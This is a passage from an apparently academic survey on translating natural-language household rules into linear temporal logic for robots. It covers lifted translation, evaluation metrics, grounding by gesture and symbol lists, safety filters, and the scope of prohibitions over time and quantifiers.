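A parser trained on "Go to the bank" may fail on "Go to the bakery" because the word "bakery" was not in its training examples. Lifted translation avoids this by removing the names before translating and putting them back afterwards. *Generalizing to New Domains by Mapping Natural Language to Lifted LTL* (2021) used this method to apply formula templates to objects that were not in the parser's training data. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, built it into Lang2LTL, a system that uses language models at each stage.

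Take a command to go to the store on Main Street, but only after visiting the bank. Lang2LTL processes it in three stages:

1. GPT-4 picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. The system compares each phrase with the entries in a map database and chooses the closest, here `walmart` and `chase`. It assigns them the placeholders A and B.
3. A smaller language model translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into F A ∧ (¬A U B). Putting the names back gives F walmart ∧ (¬walmart U chase).

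The translator in stage 3 handles at most ten operators and five placeholders, however many shops the city has. This also makes training data easy to generate. Liu and colleagues collected 1,156 commands covering 47 formula templates and permuted the placeholders to produce 49,655 training sentences.

Lifting doesn't solve the "enter" problem, and in Lang2LTL it hides the problem. A placeholder stands for a test of the robot's current state, such as being near a landmark. "Never enter A" and "Stay out of A" would therefore both become G ¬A. The planner that Liu and colleagues used also aborts when no plan can satisfy a formula, so it would leave the dusting robot standing in room 12.

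Lang2LTL correctly translated 81.8% of commands on maps of 21 cities from which it had no language data. Liu and colleagues had trained the translator to reproduce the reference formula symbol by symbol, so this figure is best read as a measure of string matching. Accuracy was 78% and 49% on two sets of commands that other groups had collected from the public. *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested Lang2LTL in three new domains. All its formulas were equivalent to the reference when placeholders stood in for the names, but only 39% to 74% were equivalent when the names also had to be correct.

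The models were less accurate on new kinds of formula than on new wordings. Accuracy dropped when the test formulas were unseen variants of familiar templates, and dropped further when the templates were new. The fine-tuned models' most common mistake was producing a well-formed formula that matched no template.

Liu and colleagues also ran the system on Spot, a four-legged robot, in two indoor spaces. Of the 58 commands they list, it translated 52 correctly. It managed "at least five times" but failed on "at least six times". Two of the other commands contained conditional rules much like norms:

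- "if you visit the staircase you must avoid the elevator after that" came out right;
- "if you visit the elevator you must visit the office after that" came out wrong.

They attributed such failures to overfitting, meaning that the translator had learned the sentence structures in its training data too narrowly. A rival system, in which a language model wrote Python code directly, behaved acceptably on only 23 of the 52 commands, but it succeeded on both "at least six times" and the rule about the office.

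Lang2LTL accepts commands like "visit the blue IKEA couch, in addition never go to the big steel door", but the "never" applies only while the robot carries out that command. Even if the translation is perfect, another component has to store G ¬A and add it to every later task to make it a standing rule.

### Filling in what the speaker left out

Lang2LTL translates what the sentence states, but rules often leave much of their meaning unstated. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write down the missing facts before it formalises anything. The paper uses twenty rules about the solid white line on German roads, drawn from court decisions, and keeps their legal phrasing, including its vagueness.

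One rule forbids a driver on a road with a solid white line to use the oncoming lane when overtaking. A single prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. *Semantic roles.* The model lists the agent (the driver), the action (overtaking), the method (using the oncoming lane), the condition, the deontic force and any exception. It also lists unstated facts, for example that such a road has at least two lanes and that the line separates opposing traffic.
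2. *Scene.* It describes the situation in plain prose, with a slower vehicle ahead and a driver who would have to cross the line to get past.
3. *Logic.* It writes a Prolog clause, using predicates from a list of sixty where they fit, and a short explanation.
4. *Output.* It puts everything into a standard layout that a person can review.

Slightly abridged, the clause for this rule is:

```
prohibited(overtake(D, V)) :-
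    driving_on(D, L1), driving_on(V, L1),
    oncoming_lane(L2, L1),
    separated_by_line(L1, Line, L2), solid_white(Line),
    do_by(overtake(D, V), use_lane(D, L2)).
```

The last condition limits the prohibition to overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, so other overtaking remains legal.

Zin and colleagues judged by hand whether each clause would run and was faithful to the rule. With GPT-4.1, the four-stage prompt got 15 of the 20 rules right. A prompt with nineteen worked examples and no stages got 12. A third method, which took input already written in simplified, more logical English, got 11, and its failures were often due to missing context. The first two prompts differed on five rules, and the four-stage prompt got four of those right. This is encouraging, but chance could easily produce a difference that small.

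The plain prompt wrongly turned a lane for traffic going straight ahead *or* turning left into a lane for both at once. All three methods failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking where the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, because none of them linked the ban to the narrowness. Prolog has no temporal operators, so "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a prohibition with no end.

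Writing out the scene could help with the running example. The description might include that a room can have two doors, or that reaching in with an arm may count as entering. But it could also lead the model to add conditions that weaken the rule, a risk Zin and colleagues don't discuss. In a Prolog clause, every condition on the right has to hold before the prohibition applies, so each guess added there makes the rule weaker. Suppose the model describes someone asleep in the room and adds `occupied(room12)`. The prohibition then no longer applies when the room is empty, so the robot can walk in, although the speaker said "never".

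### What a translation score counts

If the reference formula is G ¬in(room12) and a system produces ¬F in(room12), a test that compares strings marks the answer wrong, even though the two formulas are equivalent. If the system produces G(¬in(room12) → X ¬in(room12)), an equivalence test also marks it wrong, because the formulas differ for a robot that starts inside the room. In a trial that starts in the corridor, both lead to the right behaviour. A behavioural test can also be too lenient. If the system leaves out the G, the formula ¬in(room12) applies only to the first moment, but the robot will still pass any trial that gives it no errand in the room.

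Equivalence is the strictest of these tests that doesn't depend on spelling, and recent scores on it are low. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) trained a model on requirements from thirteen technical fields, including robotics and home automation. The model writes rigidly structured English, such as "always, not p", which a conventional parser converts to LTL. Training rewarded output that parsed and formulas that were neither contradictory nor trivially true.

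In the end, 93.7% of its outputs were well formed and 27.8% were equivalent to the reference. The 2024 models GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 7% and 15% on equivalence, in large part because they often used propositions that the task had not defined. The small models in *LTLGuard* (2026) also produced well-formed formulas more often than correct ones. Grammar constraints and well-chosen examples raised Mistral 7B's share of well-formed formulas from 10% to 93%, and its share of correct formulas, counting equivalent ones, from 7% to about 40%.

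Automatic checks for contradictions missed 71.6% of the wrong translations in Quansah and Bonnah's test. They would also miss G in(room12), a duty to stay in the forbidden room forever, because the formula is consistent. Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the undetected errors and found that 41% had an operator attached to the wrong part of the formula, such as (p U q) → r in place of p U (q → r). Another 28% mixed up until, weak until and a related operator called release.

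"Never enter that room" has at least two defensible formulas, but an equivalence test assumes that each sentence has only one right formula. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) therefore graded translations by hand in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. They gave fifteen software requirements to six models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used their own formulas only as a guide to what a good answer should contain. They conclude that such models, without special training, are becoming usable assistants for this work.

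The reported metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If two out of five attempts are right, pass@1 is 40%, pass@3 is 90% and pass@5 is 100%. A robot that hears a rule and stores one formula depends on pass@1. The figures for larger k are relevant only if a person or another system can pick out a correct attempt.

*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) uses a language model to grade translations wherever the strings differ. Its target is a richer logic that describes what groups of agents can bring about. The paper argues against equivalence tests because a faithful translation may give a proposition a different name, which leaves no common model on which to compare the two formulas. This is reasonable, and grading this way would excuse some of the naming errors that count against language models in Quansah and Bonnah's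 test. However, the score then also depends on how well the grading model interprets temporal logic.

*T3 Planner* evaluates the robot's behaviour, counting a run as a success if the path satisfies the reference formula and the robot's physical limits. It compares its system with AutoTAMP, which translates the instruction into a formula and then plans from it. T3 Planner's success rate was 30 to 40% higher, and in tests with GPT-4o most of AutoTAMP's failures came from the translation. The comparison wasn't quite even, because T3 Planner checked its plans against formulas that human annotators had already verified, while AutoTAMP had to produce its own.

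| System | Test material | What counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | generated commands in a grid world | logical equivalence | 8.7% |
| Wang and colleagues | the same | formula permits the recorded behaviour | 83.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | navigation commands in 21 cities | match with the reference formula | 81.8% |
| Zin and colleagues | 20 traffic rules | human judgement of meaning | 75% |
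| Quansah and Bonnah | requirements from 13 fields | logical equivalence | 27.8% |
| *LTLGuard*, with Mistral 7B | sentences with expected formulas | logical equivalence | about 40% |

Scores depend at least as much on which sentences are tested as on which measure is used. Lang2LTL scored 81.8% on city maps but 2.1% on Quansah and Bonnah's requirements, which nest conditions far more deeply than "go to A, then B". Most household rules are closer to the navigation commands. G ¬in(room12) is three levels deep, and nearly a third of the formulas in Quansah and Bonnah's collection have four levels or fewer. Quansah and Bonnah don't report equivalence by depth, so their system may do much better than 28% on rules this short.

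## Connecting the words to rooms, objects and people

An otherwise correct formula expresses the wrong norm if it refers to the wrong room, and the mistake is hard to notice. When a robot fetches the wrong cup, somebody can see the error and complain, but a robot that stores G ¬in(room11) when the speaker meant room 12 may work for weeks before an errand takes it into room 12.

Grounding involves three different problems, and a system can solve one and still fail at the others:

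- finding out what "that room" refers to, from a gesture, a glance, the conversation or a map;
- matching a description such as "the nursery" to a symbol that the robot's software already has;
- giving a predicate such as "near", "dirty" or "fragile" a test that the robot's sensors can run.

### What "that" refers to

Reference is deictic if it depends on the surrounding situation and anaphoric if it depends on earlier words. In "Never enter that room", the phrase "that room" is deictic if the speaker is pointing at the room. If the speaker has just mentioned that the baby is asleep in the back bedroom, the phrase is anaphoric, and the robot should identify the room from the conversation. *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) cites evidence that speakers prefer short descriptions when they can point, so the robot gets fewer words when it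 most needs to interpret a gesture.

It is hard to tell exactly what a person is pointing at. *LEGS-POMDP* (He, Tellex and Liu, 2026) represents a pointing gesture as a cone that starts at the wrist. The cone's axis is the average of three lines, drawn from the eye, the shoulder and the elbow to the wrist. On a public dataset of people pointing at things, this axis missed the target by 14.4° on average, compared with 17.0° for the best single line. At five metres, an error of 14.4° is about 1.3 metres.

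The software therefore gives every candidate a score that shrinks as its angle θ from the axis grows, exp(−θ²/2σ²), where σ sets the width of the cone. It multiplies this by a word score, which measures how well the candidate fits the words. In an example with invented numbers, σ is 15° and the speaker says "that bedroom" while pointing at the study. The word score is 0.9 for the bedroom and 0.1 for the other rooms.

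| Room | Angle from the arm | Probability from the gesture | Probability from gesture and words |
|---|---|---|---|
| study | 0° | 57% | 15% |
| bedroom | 15° | 35% | 83% |
| bathroom | 30° | 8% | 2% |

In simulated searches for an object, the robot succeeded 48% of the time with no instruction, 62% with a gesture, 71% with words and 89% with both. When the gesture pointed to the wrong place, success fell to 17%, far below the rate with no instruction.

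A robot searching for an object has to settle on one, but a robot following a prohibition can avoid everything the words might refer to. In the example, if the speaker had said only "that room", the robot could stay out of both the study and the bedroom until somebody confirmed which one the speaker meant. Until then, it would lose the use of one permitted room.

Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), in *Take That for Me*, also use the speaker's choice of demonstrative. Japanese demonstratives begin with *ko-* for things near the speaker, *so-* for things near the listener and *a-* for things far from both. The robot combines this clue with the pointing direction and the rest of the words, then compares the result with a map of 114 objects it made beforehand. If the speaker is out of view, the robot locates the voice by sound and turns toward it to see the speaker's arm. GPT-4o then chooses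 among the five most likely objects and may ask one question. The table compares the robot with a person standing in the same spot.

| Instruction | Robot, no question | Robot, one question allowed | Person, no question | Person, one question allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Bring me that stuffed pig" | 53% | 63% | 97% | 100% |
| "Bring me that doll" | 40% | 60% | 93% | 100% |
| "Bring me that" | 13% | 37% | 67% | 93% |

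Even a person picked the wrong object a third of the time when the instruction was a bare "that" and they could not ask questions. In a hallway, "Never enter that room" is closer to the last row than the middle one, even though it names a kind of thing, because every candidate is a room and the noun rules nothing out. It should help that a home has far fewer rooms than objects. Rooms also don't move, whereas Oyama and colleagues report failures when objects move after the robot has made its map.

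A speaker with a tablet can avoid much of this. *DeicticVLA* (2026) lists clicks, sketches, boxes and gaze as alternatives to pointing. It uses clicks on the robot's camera image, and a segmentation model expands each click into a region. This works only if the door is in the camera's view.

### Choosing from the robot's own list

When the speaker uses a description instead, the robot has to find the symbol it corresponds to. GinSign, the system by English and colleagues, does this with a signature, a list of every type, predicate and constant that the robot's software recognises. A small signature for a household might look like this:

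```
types        room, item
predicates   in(room), holding(item)
constants    pantry, study, room12 (rooms); mop, vase (items)
```

Suppose somebody says "Never enter the storeroom."

1. Lifted translation replaces "enter the storeroom" with a placeholder and produces G ¬prop1.
2. A small language model, BERT, reads the phrase next to the list of predicates and picks `in`.
3. The predicate `in` takes a room, so the software removes the mop and the vase from the list of constants.
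4. The same model reads the phrase next to the remaining constants and picks `pantry`. The result is G ¬in(pantry).

Choosing the predicate first keeps each decision small. The warehouse signature in the tests has 5 predicates, 80 items and 2 locations, which make 322 possible statements. GinSign picks one of the 5 predicates, then one of at most 80 items and, for a delivery, one of the 2 locations, instead of choosing among all 322 statements at once. It splits any list longer than twenty into groups, picks one entry from each group, and repeats this with the picks until one remains. Because these lists are part of the input, a developer can swap in another robot's lists without changing the model.

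English and colleagues tested GinSign on VLTL-Bench, their own collection of sentences paired with formulas in three domains. The table gives the share of formulas that were logically equivalent to the reference, first without and then with the names taken into account. The table also includes Lang2LTL, the translator from the previous section, which picks the closest entry by comparing numerical representations of the words.

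| Domain | Constants | GinSign: structure only | GinSign: with names | Lang2LTL: structure only | Lang2LTL: with names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 175 | 100% | 98.3% | 100% | 73.6% |
| Search and rescue | 44 | 100% | 93.4% | 100% | 59.0% |
| Warehouse | 82 | 100% | 95.0% | 100% | 38.8% |

GinSign's score drops only 2 to 7 percentage points when the scoring also counts the names. The warehouse domain has fewer constants than the traffic domain but is harder for most systems, because people's words differ from the symbols in the signature. For example, people say "bookbag" for `backpack` and "shipping" for `loading_dock`.

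GinSign's lead is less consistent when the test covers only the choice of constants. GPT-4o scored 70.3% in the warehouse domain, against GinSign's 94.2%, but beat GinSign in search and rescue, 95.1% to 91.1%. GPT-4o had no training on these domains, and newer models would probably do better.

English and colleagues had trained GinSign on all three signatures, but every new home has its own signature. When they left one domain out of training, accuracy for its constants was still 94% to 97%, but the F1 score was only 61% to 73%. Such a gap often means that a model handles common symbols well and rare ones badly. The figures for the left-out domains are more informative for a household than the 93% to 98% in the table.

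### When the list has no word for it

GinSign assigns a symbol to every placeholder. If the household list contained no pantry, it would still attach "storeroom" to some room. A published figure shows what this kind of substitution can do to a rule. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, illustrate their translator with the sentence "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge." The formula at the end of the figure is:

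```
¬is_grabbed(pie) U is_in(salmon, freezer)
```

Like Lang2LTL, the translator replaces each phrase with the closest entry on a predefined list of objects. Replacing "fish" with `salmon` makes no difference if salmon is the only fish in the house. If there is also cod, putting the cod away no longer lets the robot touch the pie. Replacing "fridge" with `freezer` changes the rule so that the robot may touch the pie after putting the fish in the freezer, but not after putting it in the fridge as the speaker asked.

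Yang and colleagues present the figure as an ordinary example of the translation. Some of their test tasks involve a fridge, so the error may be a drawing mistake rather than a real output. The method can easily produce such errors, though, because words that occur in similar sentences tend to get similar representations, and "fridge" and "freezer" occur in very similar sentences. A minimum similarity score would let the software reject a word that resembles nothing on the list, but it probably wouldn't catch this error because the wrong entry is so similar. A human reader might catch it, and in this system experts are supposed to verify the formulas before the robot relies on them.

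A missing predicate is harder to work around than a missing object. The household experiments used seven predicates, which cover where the robot is, what it is holding or touching, what is on or in what, and whether things are open or switched on. These predicates cannot express "Don't wake the baby." The nearest rule might be G ¬is_touched(baby), which forbids stroking the baby but allows vacuuming next to the cot. Yang and colleagues leave open-ended vocabularies to future work.

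### Tests for "near", "dirty" and "fragile"

A robot that has found the right symbol must still work out when the symbol applies. GinSign's search-and-rescue signature includes constants such as `injured_victim`, `safe_victim` and `active_gas_leak`. Software can correctly match "the hurt man" to `injured_victim` without being able to tell whether a particular person is hurt, and that person's condition may change within minutes. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulated homes by reading the locations and states of objects directly from the simulator.

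"Near" is the easiest of these words, since it only needs a distance. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, have GPT-4o fill in a template with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. With invented values, "Be quiet around the patient's bed" might become:

```
{"type": "intent", "obj": "bed", "buffer": 1.0,
 "vel_max": 0.3, "angular_vel_max": 0.5}
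```

The robot's owner can read these numbers and object to them, which is an advantage over a vague rule. But the template has no field for noise. It replaces "quiet" with "slow" and "at a distance", so a robot that beeps would still comply if it moved slowly and kept its distance. GPT-4o filled in the template correctly in 52 of 60 attempts, five for each of twelve instructions, and asked for clarification in the other eight.

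A classifier can use a camera image to give an object a score for "dirty", but somebody has to choose the cut-off. The best choice depends on the rule. A low cut-off is cautious for "Don't touch dirty things", but for "Wash the dirty plates" it makes the robot wash clean ones.

"Fragile" describes how a thing would behave if somebody dropped it, which no sensor can detect beforehand, so the robot has to guess from the material and the kind of object. Sensors can't detect ownership either. "Don't touch Anna's things" requires the robot to recognise Anna and to have a record of what belongs to her, which it might build from remarks like "that's mine".

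A robot can sometimes identify an object from the noun alone, without interpreting a harder word such as "expensive". In *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, Santos, Li and colleagues (2024) told a simulated robot not to drive over the "expensive rug", the "rug" or the "carpet", and the forbidden area was close to the right size each time. The robot didn't need a test for "expensive" because there was only one rug, but it would have needed one if there had been a cheap rug beside it.

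### Drawing the norm on the floor

Santos and colleagues don't need a list of symbols, because their software converts the words directly into a forbidden region of the floor. Take the instruction "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape":

1. A vision-language model that can search for things by description draws a box around the taped area in the camera image.
2. Depth measurements project the box onto the floor, and the software adds this patch to the areas that the robot must avoid.
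3. The software computes every combination of position and heading from which the robot could no longer avoid the patch, whatever it did next. This set is larger than the patch itself, because a moving robot needs room to turn away.
4. The robot's ordinary planner steers until the robot is about to enter that larger set. A safety filter then takes over and steers away.

The calculation in step 3 is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. It is slow, so the software starts from its previous answer each time a new region appears. An update took about three seconds in one of the simulated scenes.

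Santos and colleagues compared four versions of the robot, with and without the language input and with and without the filter. Only the version with both obeyed the instruction and avoided collisions in all three measured scenes, two simulated and one real. The planner that received the forbidden region but had no filter failed in all three scenes, so correct grounding is not enough if the planner can't react in time. In the real test, obeying the rule lengthened the trip from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds.

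The speaker's wording affected the size of the region the software marked. When the speaker named "floormat and weights" in a home gym, the marked area was 0.83 times the true size. For "exercise station", it was 4.04 times the true size and covered most of the room.

When the instruction came twelve seconds into the trip, the robot could no longer avoid the mat completely, so the filter steered it off as fast as possible. This would also help the robot that is already dusting room 12 when the instruction arrives, because the formula G ¬in(room12) could leave it stuck there.

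Feng and colleagues extend the approach to rules about distance, speed and passing underneath things. Two image models outline the object more tightly than a box would, and the software builds up its shape as the robot moves. At every step, the filter simulates 50 possible sequences of steering and acceleration, refines the best and measures how close each comes to breaking a rule. If the planner's motion leaves too small a margin, the filter substitutes the safest sequence it has found. This method handles more kinds of rule than reachability analysis, but it loses the formal guarantee because it samples a limited number of short sequences.

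| Kind of rule | Example | Runs that kept the rule | Runs that also reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing underneath | "Avoid going beneath the table" | 100% | 92% |
| Distance | "Stay away from chairs" | 100% | 80% |
| Speed | "Move slowly on the carpet" | 93% | 90% |
| Combination | avoid the table and move slowly on the carpet | 93% | 73% |
| Vague intent | "Be extra careful near stairs" | 100% | 60% |

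The robot usually failed by running out of time rather than by breaking the rule. The vaguest rules had the lowest success rate, but that result comes from only ten runs. On simple areas to avoid, such as rugs and a swimming pool, Feng and colleagues' system kept the rule in every run. Santos and colleagues' detection method, combined with the new filter, kept it in 70% of runs and timed out in 45% because its regions were too large. All these runs were in simulation with perfect sensors. On a real robot in a cluttered office, Feng and colleagues' system also obeyed "Don't go under the standing desk".

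These methods work less well for a whole room than for a rug. From the hallway, the camera sees a door and perhaps a strip of floor behind it. If the software marks that strip as forbidden, the robot can't enter through that door, but it may still use a second one. Marking all of room 12 as forbidden on a floor plan would rule out both entrances. Feng and colleagues also cap the number of active rules, which is reasonable for a single trip but risky for a ban that has to last for weeks.

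### How much of the robot counts as inside

A robot's position estimate is a point, usually at the centre of its base, while the robot itself takes up space. Feng and colleagues' simulated robot has a base radius of 0.25 metres. Three definitions of being inside are then possible:

| Definition | The robot counts as inside when its centre is |
|---|---|
| any part of the base is over the line | less than 0.25 m outside the doorway |
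| the centre is over the line | past the doorway |
| the whole base is over the line | at least 0.25 m past the doorway |

The strictest and loosest definitions differ by half a metre. Feng and colleagues' filter intervenes when the predicted margin drops to 0.25 metres, which in effect applies the strictest definition. This suits a prohibition, but under a requirement such as "Wait in room 12", the robot could comply by putting just the edge of its base over the threshold while blocking the hallway. Software that uses a single test for in(room12) will therefore be too lax about either the prohibition or the requirement.

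An additional buffer can block the robot's route. In a hallway 0.8 metres wide, this robot can never keep its edge more than 0.3 metres from the doorway, so a larger buffer would stop it from passing the forbidden room at all.

None of the three definitions covers a robot reaching into the room with its arm. Whether the speaker would object depends on the reason for the instruction. The speaker won't mind the robot reaching in for the mop if the floor of room 12 has just been varnished, but might if a baby is asleep behind the door or the room is full of glassware. Since the sentence doesn't include the reason, a cautious default would count the arm as part of the robot.

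### When the room changes its name or its use

Suppose the speaker says "Never enter the nursery" and room 12 is the nursery at the time. A year later it is an office and the baby sleeps in room 9. The rule could have meant either of these:

```
G ¬in(room12)
G ∀r (nursery(r) → ¬in(r))
```

The upper formula refers to a fixed place, so it still bans the robot from the old nursery now that it is an office. The lower one refers to whichever room is the nursery at each moment, so the ban moves to room 9. Philosophers call these the *de re* and *de dicto* readings, respectively. Saying "Never enter that room" while pointing favours the *de re* reading. A description could have either reading, and the robot behaves the same way under both until the baby changes rooms.

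Renaming a room should not affect the ban, and it won't if the robot stores the identifier `room12`. A robot that stores the word "nursery" and looks it up before each trip is less safe. If somebody relabels the room "office", the word has no exact match, and a system that always picks the nearest entry will attach the ban to another room. English and colleagues list a related limit of GinSign, which assumes that the signature stays fixed during use. Keeping both the identifier and the original sentence would at least let a person see that the two no longer agree.

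Regions on the floor have the opposite weakness. Santos and colleagues' software adds new regions but never removes old ones, so after somebody takes down caution tape, the robot still treats the floor behind it as forbidden.

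## Scope: how long, which cases and whom a rule covers

"Don't go in there" doesn't specify how long the rule lasts, which cases it covers or whom it binds, even after the software has linked "there" to the right room. Together, these make up the rule's scope. In grammar, scope means the part of a sentence that a word such as "not" or "every" governs, and this often determines which cases a rule covers. A robot that has stored the wrong scope may behave correctly for days before anyone notices the error.

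### Now, tonight or always

Somebody mopping the floor, somebody with a guest asleep and somebody who keeps chemicals in room 12 might all say "Don't go in there." They need different formulas:

| What the speaker means | Formula |
|---|---|
| for the next ten minutes | G[0,10 min] ¬in(room12) |
| until morning | ¬in(room12) W morning |
| always | G ¬in(room12) |

The ten-minute version needs signal temporal logic because plain LTL doesn't measure elapsed time. For the sleeping guest, U would work as well as W, since morning comes whatever the robot does. All three formulas forbid the same movements for the first ten minutes, so the robot's behaviour during that time doesn't show which formula the robot has stored.

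Yang and colleagues' translator gives prohibitions the longest possible duration. The examples in its prompt translate "don't turn on A" and "please do not pick up A" into G ("always") formulas, like "never go to A". This caused no problems in their experiments, where each set of constraints belonged to a single task. But if a household robot kept such formulas for weeks, an instruction to stay off a wet floor would remain in force permanently, even after the floor had dried.

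Kasenberg and colleagues' robot also stores "You must not leave the store" with no end date and drops it only when the user says "You may leave the store." In their sample dialogue, the robot applies the rule retroactively. It has already left the store when the user states the rule, but it includes leaving the store when asked which rules it broke. This is useful for discussing how a rule would have applied, but most speakers probably expect a rule to start when they state it.

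Wang and colleagues gave every recorded run a horizon of twenty steps, so in their data "always" means "for twenty steps" and "eventually" means "within twenty steps".

Some rules have two durations. "This month, don't vacuum between one and three" names the hours when the robot must be quiet and the month in which the rule is in force. *Knowledge Representation for High-Level Norms and Violation Inference in Logic Programming* (2018) describes a formal language that records these separately, as a norm's internal and external time. LTL can express both if the robot has a proposition for each:

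```
(quietHours → ¬vacuuming) W monthEnd
```

A translator that loses `quietHours` stops the vacuuming for a month, and one that loses `monthEnd` bans it every afternoon from then on.

A limit on how many times a robot may do something also depends on a period that the speaker may not mention. One of Yang and colleagues' constraints is "you can visit hallway at most three times". LTL has no numbers, so the formula describes four separate visits and forbids that sequence. The limit makes sense for one delivery. As a standing rule, it would permanently ban the robot from the hallway after its third visit, which could happen on the first morning.

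The reason given for an instruction often makes clear how long it applies. "Don't go in there, the floor's wet" suggests an hour or so, but a translator that outputs only G ¬in(room12) ("always stay out of room 12") omits the reason.

### None of the windows, or not all of them

"Don't open all the windows" could mean that every window should stay shut, perhaps because it is raining, or that the robot may open some but not all of them, perhaps to avoid a draught. "Don't open any windows" has only the first meaning.

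Once time comes in, there are two versions of "not all". Suppose the room has three windows:

| Formula | In plain words | Robot opens two and leaves the third shut | Robot opens and closes each in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| G ∀w ¬open(w) | no window is ever open | broken | broken |
| G ¬∀w open(w) | the windows are never all open at once | kept | kept |
| ∃w G ¬open(w) | at least one window stays shut for good | kept | broken |

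Someone worried about a draught wants the middle formula. Kasenberg and colleagues' grammar for spoken instructions can produce equivalents of the other two, but it can't produce this one with a variable, because quantifiers have to come before G. A developer could get around this by naming each window, as in G ¬(open1 ∧ open2 ∧ open3).

One way to choose a reading is to follow word order. Linguists call a reading surface scope if the words take effect in the order they appear, and inverse scope if they take effect in the opposite order. In "Don't open all the windows", the negation comes first, so surface scope gives "not all". The parser in *Universal Dependencies to Logical Forms with Negation Scope* (2017) has rules that similarly place the negation outside "every" in "Not every man came", which is a safe choice because "not every" hardly has another reading.

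The choice is less safe when the quantifier comes later in the sentence. *The lexical and grammatical sources of neg-raising inferences* (2019) describes an experiment that uses "Ann didn't greet everyone politely" as an example in its instructions. Participants read that speakers often use this sentence to mean that she was polite to only some people, or that she was polite to nobody, with a suggestion to leave the response slider in the middle. This is the researchers' judgement about an example, not a result, but the sentence's grammar is close to that of the window rule.

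Word order can also suggest the wrong reading. The surface-scope reading of "Every vote doesn't count" is "No vote counts", but a speaker may well mean "Not all votes count". In *Corpus evidence for the role of world knowledge in ambiguity reduction*, Attali, Pearl and Scontras (2022) cite experiments in which children and adults interpret such sentences differently and adults disagree considerably among themselves. They look for part of the explanation in world knowledge, especially a strong prior expectation that the thing in question happens.

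If something similar applies to instructions, the robot's routine is a clue to what the speaker means. When a robot opens every window each morning, "Don't open all the windows" sounds like a request to leave a few shut. A parser given only the sentence can't use this clue. A robot that has to guess can satisfy all three formulas by keeping every window shut, but the speaker may then come home to a stuffy room.

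### Counting what the robot leaves behind

A rule about "everything" raises a different problem when the robot can't comply in full. The shopping robot has the rule "Leave the store while holding everything", but it can afford either the glasses or the watch, not both, and its rule against stealing takes priority.

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, add a third kind of variable to LTL alongside ∀ and ∃. They call it "costly" and write it in angle brackets. The cost of breaking a rule is then the number of objects for which the formula fails. Here is their version of the rule, with an all-or-nothing version for comparison:

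```
counted           ⟨o⟩. F(leave ∧ holding(o))
all or nothing    F(leave ∧ ∀o holding(o))
```

The costs of the robot's main options are:

| What the robot does | Items stolen | Cost, counted | Cost, all or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| buys the glasses and leaves | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| buys the glasses and steals the watch | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| steals both | 2 | 0 | 0 |

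The planner rejects the last two plans because a theft outweighs any reduction in the other columns' penalties. With the counted rule, it prefers buying the glasses to leaving with nothing. Buying the watch would be just as good, and the robot tells the user so when asked why it bought the glasses. With the all-or-nothing rule, both remaining plans have a penalty of 1, so the robot has no reason to buy anything and may come home with nothing.

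Counting isn't always right, though, because someone who tells a robot to bring all four legs of a table has little use for three. English uses "all" and "everything" for both counted and all-or-nothing rules. Kasenberg and colleagues' robot does too when it lists its rules, treating a counted variable as "every" and saying that it must leave "while holding everything". The researchers considered a wording with "as little as possible" but thought that it would make the sentences needlessly complex. Their grammar for spoken instructions has no counted variables, so a developer has to supply them.

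Violations of a prohibition need counting too. If a rule against stealing doesn't count them, a robot that had to take one unpaid item would lose nothing more by taking a second. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) describes an older logic that labelled each violation with the norm's number but couldn't represent several violations of the same norm.

Kasenberg and colleagues count the objects for which a rule is broken, but not how many times it is broken. The rule in the running example, G ¬in(room12), has no variable to count over, so the penalty is 1 whether the robot enters once or fifty times. A robot that only minimises this penalty would treat room 12 like any other room after its first visit. The software could prevent this by starting a new copy of the rule each time it is broken, so that every visit has its own penalty.

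### "Before" and "until"

For "Don't pick up the pie before putting the fish in the fridge", the choice is between strong and weak until:

```
strong    ¬grabbed(pie) U in(fish, fridge)
weak      ¬grabbed(pie) W in(fish, fridge)
```

If the fish goes into the fridge and the robot then picks up the pie, both formulas are true. If the robot picks up the pie while the fish is still out, both are false. They disagree when the robot leaves the pie and the fish alone:

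| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | every later moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot has the pie | no | no | no | no |
| fish is in the fridge | no | no | no | no |

This sequence violates the strong formula but satisfies the weak one. The speaker surely means the weak reading, as with "Don't go in until I say so".

Yang and colleagues use both strong and weak until. Their figure with the pie and the fish uses strong until. Their prompt uses weak until for "you cannot put A on B before grab C", as does their worked example for a rule about a bedside table and a bookshelf. They don't comment on the difference.

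It would have a large effect in their system, because the component that monitors the robot prevents it from finishing while a duty is outstanding. In the worked example, the robot delivers a book and tries to stop. The monitor blocks this because other constraints still require the robot to visit the television and put the mail on the office table. After those errands, the monitor blocks it again, because the robot has been in the hallway and therefore has to visit a statue. With strong until, a robot sent to dust the shelves couldn't finish until the fish was in the fridge, and if there were no fish in the house, it could never finish.

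An instruction without "don't" may need more than weak until (W). Yang and colleagues' prompt also uses W to translate "pick up A before going to B", so a robot that does neither complies. This is right if the speaker is stating a condition for going to B, but somebody handing out chores probably wants both things done, which requires an F ("eventually") for each.

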